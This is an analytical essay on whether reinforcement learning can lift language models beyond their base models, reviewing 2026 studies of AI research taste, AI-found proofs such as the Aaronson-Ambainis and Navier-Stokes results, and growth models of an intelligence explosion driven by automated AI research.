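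The comparison between families isn't entirely fair, because the Qwen models were base models, while the Llama model had already been post-trained. Some of Qwen's larger gain may have come from learning to present answers properly. But Rahman and colleagues have better evidence that preparation matters more than the family. Qwen models also levelled off early on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. A Llama base model failed under all three kinds of weak supervision, but succeeded under all three after more pretraining on mathematics and training to imitate written-out reasoning. Training to imitate only the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, didn't work.

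Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so a model that gains 30 points from training on them must already have had most of the ability. This supports the view that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities, at least when the signal is weak. Outside mathematics and programming, weak signals may therefore be good enough in subjects that pretraining covers well. They are least likely to be enough when a model has to go beyond its training text, as it would to improve past human data.

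### Judging research

Parts of AI research can't be checked automatically, since no program can determine whether a proposed project is worth months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as well as researchers in that field.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

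Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. The other models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models in the main comparison had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached about 60% roughly half the time. Each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

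There are some signs that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same 12 points when it had to score proposals one at a time. It also chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway. Hiding the question raised their scores on the same-question pairs by 17 points. A consistent mistake like this should be easier to correct than a lack of judgement.

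The comparison also favours the people, because the researchers whose choices became the labels had discussed those choices with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Even a model that agreed with the ten researchers could be wrong about which project would succeed.

For self-improvement, the low agreement between the researchers may matter more than the models' scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If every pair has a right answer and people make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means each person is right about 62% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68%, equivalent to each person being right 80% of the time, by using only revised judgements that researchers felt strongly confident in. Requiring a wide gap between the scores raised it further. But this meant discarding most of the judgements,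 presumably including those on the closest pairs.

A model trained on such labels would learn from a poor signal in a field where its pretraining may not help much. Averaging many people's opinions would remove independent mistakes but not shared ones. In the recorded discussions, the most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was researchers' differing expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Experiments can settle those disagreements, but collecting more opinions won't.

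### Learning taste from citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations as a much larger supply of human judgements. The researchers took 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and made 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair were from the same field and had similar dates, but one had clearly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct predictions.

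A prediction counted only if the model chose the same paper when the two appeared in the opposite order, so random guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Papers up to 2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 82.7% | 83.1% |

The larger trained model slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6% on the older papers. The 2025 results matter more because those papers came out after the ones used in training. These results are good evidence that the models learned general signs that a paper will be cited. Models without such training may do much worse. *TastyBench*, a preliminary 2025 study, found leading models quite bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, though it used a different test.

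Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge as a verifier. A second model proposed several follow-up ideas to a paper, the judge compared every pair of them, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. When a test prompt asked for a follow-up to the paper by Wu and colleagues on the limits of RLVR, the model proposed a bonus for promising attempts that differ from what the base model would usually write. The trained model's ideas won more comparisons of potential impact than those of its untrained version, but potential impact is a prediction made without trying the idea.

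The results of this experiment and TASTE are compatible. Tong and colleagues trained their judges on hundreds of thousands of examples, while the models in TASTE had no special training for the task. An abstract usually reports how the work turned out, while readers of a proposal have to guess. Citations also partly reflect fashionable topics and broad usefulness, which may be easier to recognise than good research.

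Citations are an outside signal, so the information argument doesn't apply to them. A model trained on them could learn what a field values better than any one member of the field. It would find it harder to learn where the field is wrong, because citations reflect the field's own opinions. The model that judges ideas also stays fixed after training while the model that proposes them keeps changing, so long training could favour ideas that merely sound important. New citations would eventually correct this, but they take years to arrive.

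*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that models have more trouble with concrete plans than with choosing topics. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers published in the same four areas in 2026. The models proposed similar tasks and methods but rarely the specific approaches that people pursued. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the models' proposals below the real papers, by the widest margin on expected chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so these were probably not opportunities that people had missed. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, though, since published papers are mostly projects that worked.

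Models do better when results come back quickly. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, where each task had a score, the best model used computing power more efficiently than the experts. A company could try to train a model to choose projects by carrying out its proposals and rewarding it for the outcomes. Those outcomes would provide a real correcting signal and could show that the experts had been wrong. But each project might take weeks and a lot of computing power, and a verdict of success or failure would provide at most one bit of information.

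## Whether AI results have gone beyond human data

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove. No human text contained the proofs, so AI has produced something beyond human data. These results don't settle whether reinforcement learning has a limit, because the systems also relied on pretraining and search, and some had expert help, any of which could have made the difference.

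### A proof in three days

In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect when x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. Let v be the variance of f and d its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. The conjecture is that some bit has influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

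The conjecture matters for quantum computing. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the most influential bit, and the number of bits it needs grows only as a fixed power of T. A quantum computer then couldn't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads on most random inputs.

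The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using a research system it built, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof during its third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford have since worked through the argument and written an explanation for other experts. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it.

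### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians and running on an unreleased model, found the result.

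OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write the proof in Lean and check it. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Willison also quotes OpenAI as saying that it launched the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems.

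Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already worked in this area for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. If the training data included their drafts, the model started from unpublished human work. The rumour itself was also useful, because it suggested that a very large search might succeed.

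Lean's check shows that the theorem is right, but may not show how the agents found it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that shows OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. Their position determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Claude, of a more general version of this hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. He did not publish a written proof because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

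People contributed much more here than in PSI's three-day run. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. He combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then went well beyond the mathematics Alpöge had mastered. The argument derives from one that the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem. Alpöge had recognised a more limited form of Stepanov's argument in an AI-written proof from OpenAI, so AI-written mathematics may already be helping people and models discover more mathematics.

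The checking was unusually thorough. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two whose own reliability has been formally proved.

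### Hundreds of problems, mostly from one prompt each

As of October 6, OpenAI had published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases.

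Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens. By that estimate, even if every failed attempt used as many tokens as a successful one, each result took at most about 215 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the number used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

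One exception was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, for which OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already shown that the important zeros lie within 3/8 of Riemann's line.

### What the proofs establish

People who say that AI has gone beyond human data may mean that its output is new, that it has done something no person had done, or that reinforcement learning gave it an ability its base model lacked.

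A model can probably write something nobody has written before just by multiplying two random 50-digit numbers. These proofs are much more impressive because experts wanted them and couldn't find them. Some researchers had built research programmes around the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

The systems therefore did what no person had done, though people may have been able to do it. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved his conjecture given some more years. The Riemann proof is best described as joint work by Alpöge and Claude. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, because in most cases people only chose the problem and wrote the prompt.

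All of these results are also in mathematics, so they don't conflict with the argument from information theory, which is only about limits on what a model can learn about the world without experiments.

It is much harder to tell whether reinforcement learning was responsible. The October results suggest that an enormous search isn't always necessary. If a model solves a problem in a few hours from one prompt, it probably isn't relying on a one-in-a-billion accident. With 4,000 problems, some successes may have been lucky, but hundreds of successes suggest that the model can often find such proofs. That ability could come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

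Two companies now have systems with this ability. On November 23, Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Valiant conjectured that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. OpenAI published a proof later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the lower bound from each proof, and Anthropic's is somewhat stronger. Because both companies have a proof, a secret technique that only one of them has is unlikely to explain the recent progress. But both use extensive pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the two proofs don't show which of these methods is responsible.

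The dates of OpenAI's work offer a better clue. On August 28, the company began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It launched the agents only four or five days later. Pretraining a leading model usually takes much longer, so the August training may have been reinforcement learning, or another late stage, on an existing base model. But OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of training it was, and the base model may have been new.

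### New methods or new combinations

If the proofs used only known methods, it would be easier to believe that a base model already contained everything needed to produce them. Much of the expert comment so far describes new combinations of existing work. PSI's proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. The researchers who worked through it told PSI that it also extends several lines of earlier research, and that "Everything is brought together in a rather magical way."

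The same is largely true of OpenAI's step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that it proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the number theory of the last 50 years in the full proof of the hypothesis. Few people, if any, know all of that well. A model that has read it all may have an advantage that comes more from pretraining than from reinforcement learning.

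One of the October proofs seems more original. It settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she writes that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way of writing information so that a few random checks can reveal errors. She called the new code "alien craziness" and said it was different from two standard codes, which she named.

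This is mild evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its base model's usual answers. If it did, training should rarely lead to a construction that a specialist finds alien. But base models also produce strange ideas, most of them bad, and a search that tests ideas well could pick out the rare one that works. Moshkovitz was also giving a first reaction to a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help.

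Some of the October proofs depend on others in the same release. One, which relies on two other new results, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. A system can apparently prove easier theorems first and reuse them to prove a harder one, which lets it prove more without any change to the model's parameters.

### How the ceiling could survive

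None of these proofs rules out a ceiling, because a base model trained on the literature might occasionally produce each of the steps.

Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices, such as which intermediate result to aim for. The base model makes each choice correctly 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 70%. The table shows how many tries each model would need on average in this invented example:

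| Model | Complete attempts, with a check only at the end | Tries at single choices, with a check after each one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10^20 | 200 |
| After reinforcement learning | About 1,250 | About 29 |

If the system can check only the finished proof, the base model will practically never find a correct one, while the trained model can find one with a modest search, which is consistent with the middle view. If the system can check every choice, the base model needs only about seven times as many tries as the trained one, and search could make up the difference. Real research falls somewhere in between, because Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it will help complete the proof.

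If proofs that the base model would find once in 10^20 attempts count as below the supposed ceiling, the ceiling no longer limits anything that matters in practice. To make a claim that evidence could refute, defenders of the ceiling have to specify a token budget. They could claim, for example, that OpenAI's base model would also have solved the Navier–Stokes problem within 130 billion tokens.

### The comparison that would decide it

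Researchers could test such a claim by giving a leading model and its base model the same open problems, tools, proof checker and number of tokens. Neither model should get hints from people, and the training data should contain no solutions. The researchers would then increase the number of tokens and count how many problems each model solves.

If the base model catches up with the trained model when both get more attempts at each problem, as it did in Yue and colleagues' tests of much smaller models, reinforcement learning mainly reduces the amount of search needed. If the trained model's lead lasts or grows up to the largest practical number of attempts, training has made it able to solve problems that the base model could not solve through search alone.

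The base model would need some preparation for this to be fair. It may not know how to use a proof checker or when to stop, so it could fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Researchers could first train it to imitate a few routine sessions with the tools that include no research mathematics.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as equal computing power. Suppose the reinforcement learning used as much computing power as 8,000 attempts at a problem, and the test has 4,000 problems. If the base model gets one attempt per problem, like the trained model, the comparison shows whether training extended what a model can do with the same computing power per problem. If the base model also gets the computing power that went into training, it can make two more attempts per problem, for a total of three. The comparison then shows whether training was a better use of that computing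 power than search by repeated attempts.

Even if the base model fails every attempt at a problem, its success rate may not be zero. If it fails all n independent attempts, its success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At a million tokens per attempt, 130 billion tokens allow 130,000 attempts. If all of them failed, the success rate would be below about 1 in 43,000 with the same confidence. That would be strong evidence about a search of that size, but a search a thousand times larger might still succeed.

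A benchmark from the research group Epoch AI already has much of what this test needs. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove Lean statements of the problems within a fixed budget. Comparing finished systems can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the systems also differ in size and pretraining. Running each system's base model on the same problems would help. Researchers could also apply the same reinforcement learning to an older, weaker base model. If that model still solved few of the problems, better pretraining would explain much of the newer model's success.

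## What each answer implies for an intelligence explosion

AI could speed up its own progress through a direct loop, in which a model keeps training on tasks it sets itself, or a research loop, in which AI systems help build the next model. A ceiling on reinforcement learning would end the direct loop but only hinder the research loop. How much it hinders the research loop would depend on what the ceiling limits.

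### From Good's argument to software alone

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

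Good's argument leaves out how long each improvement takes. If each machine designs a better one but takes twice as long as the last, progress slows down. Good also starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, and a model with a low elicitation ceiling might never reach that level. In a quotation from organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he said machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. Automated researchers limited by a low ceiling might have the same strengths and the same weakness.

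Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether an explosion could happen with a fixed stock of chips, since sceptics often object that better chips take years to design and manufacture. Software here means everything except the hardware, including model designs, data and training methods such as reinforcement learning. The analysis starts when AI can do the whole job of any researcher who works remotely. A company could then run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and Forethought expects progress to speed up sharply. For an explosion, the pace would also have to keep rising after that jump.

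### When each doubling comes sooner

Eth and Davidson, who wrote the analysis for Forethought, used a simple growth model to work out when that happens. Let S be the level of AI software and C all the research input so far. The model assumes, in suitable units,

S = C^r

research input per month = S

The number r measures how much software improves as research accumulates, allowing for the fact that the easiest ideas run out first. To double S, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the research also gets done twice as fast, because the AI researchers themselves run on the better software. Each doubling therefore takes

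2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, a doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the previous one and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows.

The table starts from a doubling time of six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace with human researchers:

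| r | First doubling | Second | Tenth | All ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

An automated workforce would presumably start faster, shrinking all these times proportionally. At r = 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take only about 4.6 years. *From AGI to ASI* describes this kind of growth as hyperbolic and points out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before its rate becomes infinite.

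### How well anyone knows r

If software and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the doubling time of research input divided by the doubling time of software. Forethought concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1.

The data are too rough to estimate r with much confidence. For language models, Forethought uses Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Suppose, for illustration, that research input doubled every year. Then r would be 1.5, but the interval would allow anything from 0.86 to 2.4.

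Forethought also measures research input by the number of researchers, although their computing power for experiments grew too. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If computing for experiments grew as fast and mattered as much as labour, then research input grew by √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 times a year, doubling every 8 months, and r would be exactly 1.

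An elicitation ceiling makes past growth an even less reliable guide. Forethought uses a doubling time of 6 months instead of 8, partly because Epoch's figure leaves out post-training improvements. It cites an analysis in which a single post-training innovation often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. With the 6-month figure, r in the example rises from 1 to 1.33. But if the sharpening view is right, some of those gains came from drawing out unused abilities from pretraining, which developers can do only once per base model. Whether the loop accelerates could then depend on gains that won't continue.

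### A cap on each AI researcher

The mildest possibility is that a ceiling limits how good each AI researcher can get, while better software keeps making the researchers cheaper and faster. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. So even a ceiling at roughly today's level of ability would allow enormous economic change.

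A cap on quality might prevent an explosion, because doubling the software level might no longer double research input. If each doubling instead multiplies research input by 2^a, with a less than 1, it takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates only if a is above 0.83. Each doubling takes about 0.95 times as long as the one before if a = 0.9, and about 1.1 times as long if a = 0.7.

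Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to expect *a* to be below 1. A second team doing the same research as the first adds hardly anything, whereas a second factory doing the same work as the first doubles output. Extra researchers help only if they can divide up the work, and some work has to happen in sequence. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try out changes and learn from the results.

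Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the outcome depends on how fast the technology for working in parallel improves, including ways to coordinate teams of AI agents. If it keeps pace with the number of researchers, the usual model holds. If it lags somewhat, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. A value of r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, and Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how fast this technology improves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

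Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, partly because each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without any extra copies. A ceiling on quality would remove this source of growth and leave the one that depends on many copies working in parallel. Growth from parallel work is harder to achieve when the copies share blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

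### A falling r, or a full stop

A ceiling could also take effect gradually, if each improvement in training brings smaller gains as a model nears its limit. In the growth model, r would then fall over time. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 after each doubling. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next five take about 5.3, 5.0, 5.0, 5.4 and 6.4 months. Software would improve 64-fold in under three years, but by then each doubling would be taking longer than the last. A new base model with more unused ability might raise r again, so progress over many years could look like a series of S-shaped curves.

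In the harshest case, gains stop completely at the ceiling until a new base model is ready. Forethought treats the months that a large training run takes as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion. It replies, correctly, that better algorithms can shorten the runs, but a company has to divide each efficiency gain between shortening the run and doing more training. If training becomes four times as efficient, the company can do the equivalent of four times as much training in the same time, or twice as much in half the time. If it always chose six-month runs, it would get two new base models a year, and progress could accelerate only if each one brought a bigger improvement than the last.

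| What the ceiling does | Direct loop | Research loop |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the quality of each AI researcher | Ends once the model reaches the cap | Can still accelerate if extra copies and speed are enough |
| Lowers r gradually | Speeds up at first, then slows | Does the same, unless new base models restore r |
| Stops all gains until the next base model | Stops | Continues in steps, at the pace of pretraining |

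The research loop survives all three cases in some form, provided that the skills AI research needs lie below the ceiling.

The direct loop can keep going only if the model can pass the ceiling, which it can on the self-play view and, more slowly, on the middle view. But even a loop that never stops might not accelerate. AlphaGo Zero far surpassed human players without setting off an explosion, because skill at Go didn't help it train faster. A language model's direct loop would speed up only if what the model learned made further learning easier, for example by making it better at writing useful practice tasks. On the middle view, harder problems would also slow the loop, because they tend to need longer attempts.

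### The argument about computing power

Many sceptics think that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back a research loop long before a lack of ability did. In the growth model, if labour and experiments count equally, as in Cotra's estimate, and only labour grows because the stock of chips is fixed, then doubling the software level multiplies research input by √2, so a = 0.5. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, and an explosion would need r above 2.

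Forethought answers that better algorithms have historically also made experiments more efficient. If each doubling of the software level also doubles the number of useful experiments that the same chips can run, research input grows by a factor of √(2 × 2) = 2. Then a is back to 1, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and the model no longer has a bottleneck.

The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas in models nearly as large as the next one, and that size keeps growing, bigger experiments will use up much of the efficiency gain. Suppose each doubling of the software level allows only √2 times as many useful experiments. Then a is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.06 times as long as the last, so progress slows slightly. Nobody has good measurements of how many more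 useful experiments a doubling allows, and a modest error in either direction would change the result. Some delays also occur because steps have to be done in order, and more efficient algorithms reduce these delays only if they shorten the steps themselves. Trammell notes that a training run consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones.

In reality, chips won't stay fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that even if the software loop never takes off or soon levels off, AI could still drive an explosion by also improving chip technology or the whole chain of production. These loops might start more gradually but could become very fast. They think each could raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That figure is very speculative, but the basic argument doesn't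 depend on it. A ceiling on reinforcement learning would affect these loops only by limiting how capable the AI systems doing the engineering are.

### Self-improvement with losses

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. He says recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that friction doesn't cancel the gains. He expects friction to undermine all three assumptions. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but still predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

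Lambert's best argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower one number, such as a model's error on a test set, by trying many changes, but good researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at other things. He also doubts that getting better at the tasks used in reinforcement learning will make models correspondingly better at building models. If he is right, reinforcement learning could have no ceiling on mathematics problems and still contribute little to a research loop.

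Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more people learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence included a study finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The idea adds little to Lambert's case, because patents per person are a poor measure of progress in AI and r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

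It is unclear how much Lambert and Forethought disagree. In the growth model, the software level rises in a straight line when r is 0.5, because each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Forethought expects r to be well above 0.5. But Lambert may be thinking of how capable the models seem. If a model gains about the same amount of ability each time the software level doubles, then exponential growth in software, with r = 1, would also look like a straight line. Eight months after Lambert's essay, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This is some evidence against a straight line on either reading, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

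### Other routes and published scenarios

In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) names four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, a new technological paradigm, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. In a longer report, *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind write that AI could take these routes at the same time.

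A ceiling on reinforcement learning would affect these routes differently. More scaling would raise the ceiling by producing better base models, but it needs data. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that developers may overcome a data shortage by training on data that the systems generate through their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. Scaling would then partly depend on the same question as the direct loop, which is whether self-generated data can teach the model something new.

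A new paradigm could avoid the ceiling. Silver plans to have systems learn without pretraining, so there would be no base model to limit them. In the discussion Patel hosted, O'Neill said the outcome depends on how far today's combination of transformers (the usual design of language models) and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, even AIs with limited research abilities might find something much better.

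Coordination is the route most compatible with a cap on quality. *From AGI to ASI* roughly defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. A million agents, each no better than a good professional, might meet that definition if they worked together well enough. Trammell's question about how much work they can do in parallel is therefore relevant again here.

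The best-known published scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), assumes that reinforcement learning will keep improving models. Its fictional company trains one model almost continuously on a growing range of tasks. The company trains a later model by repeatedly having copies work on a problem for a long time, then teaching the model to reach the same results quickly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. This is close to the self-play view. But the scenario also assumes that research taste is harder to train than coding, because the feedback is slower and the data scarcer. A vast number of superhuman programmers therefore speeds up the company's algorithmic progress only about fourfold at first.

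The same group's later AI Futures Model treats coding automation and improvements in research taste separately. Trammell borrows its term "research taste" for how each AI researcher could improve over time. If research taste were limited, this kind of forecast would predict a period in which AI writes nearly all the code and progress is several times faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating.

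### What each view predicts

If reinforcement learning only sharpens base models, each doubling of reinforcement learning on the same base model should improve it less than the last, and the large jumps should come with new base models. A new base model should also match its predecessor's best results after less reinforcement learning. Companies often change the base model, the training and the surrounding software in the same release, so outsiders would see this pattern only if companies disclosed which models share a base.

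On the self-play view, training alone should produce steady gains for as long as a company pays for computing power and has a reliable check. Progress should also be very uneven, with mathematics and programming advancing much faster than fields where feedback is slow or unreliable. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described an extreme version to Patel when asked what might prevent superintelligence by 2036. AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment but remain much less capable in real use. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some wider improvement. If progress in uncheckable fields followed soon after progress in mathematics, that would be evidence for Millidge's view and would make a direct loop much more important for AI research.

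The middle view also predicts gains without a new base model, but only from easier problems to harder ones. A model should master problems slightly longer or harder than those it can already solve, and stall when the remaining problems are all much harder. Adding easier related problems should then restart progress, while more attempts at the hard problems alone should not. It would be evidence against this view if models regularly solved problems far beyond any they had practised.

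If AI-run research gets past the ceiling, progress should speed up across successive models, whatever happens during each model's training. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score should halve in less and less time, even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips grow no faster than before. A single jump in pace wouldn't be enough to show this, since a one-off gain from automating part of the work would look the same.

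This may be testable soon. According to Salvaggio, Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best people at AI research in a couple of months and at least equal the best experts in every field by 2030. If AI reaches that level in research and the doubling times still don't shorten, ability was not the main bottleneck. Likelier explanations would be limited computing power, work that must happen in sequence, or a shortage of good ideas.
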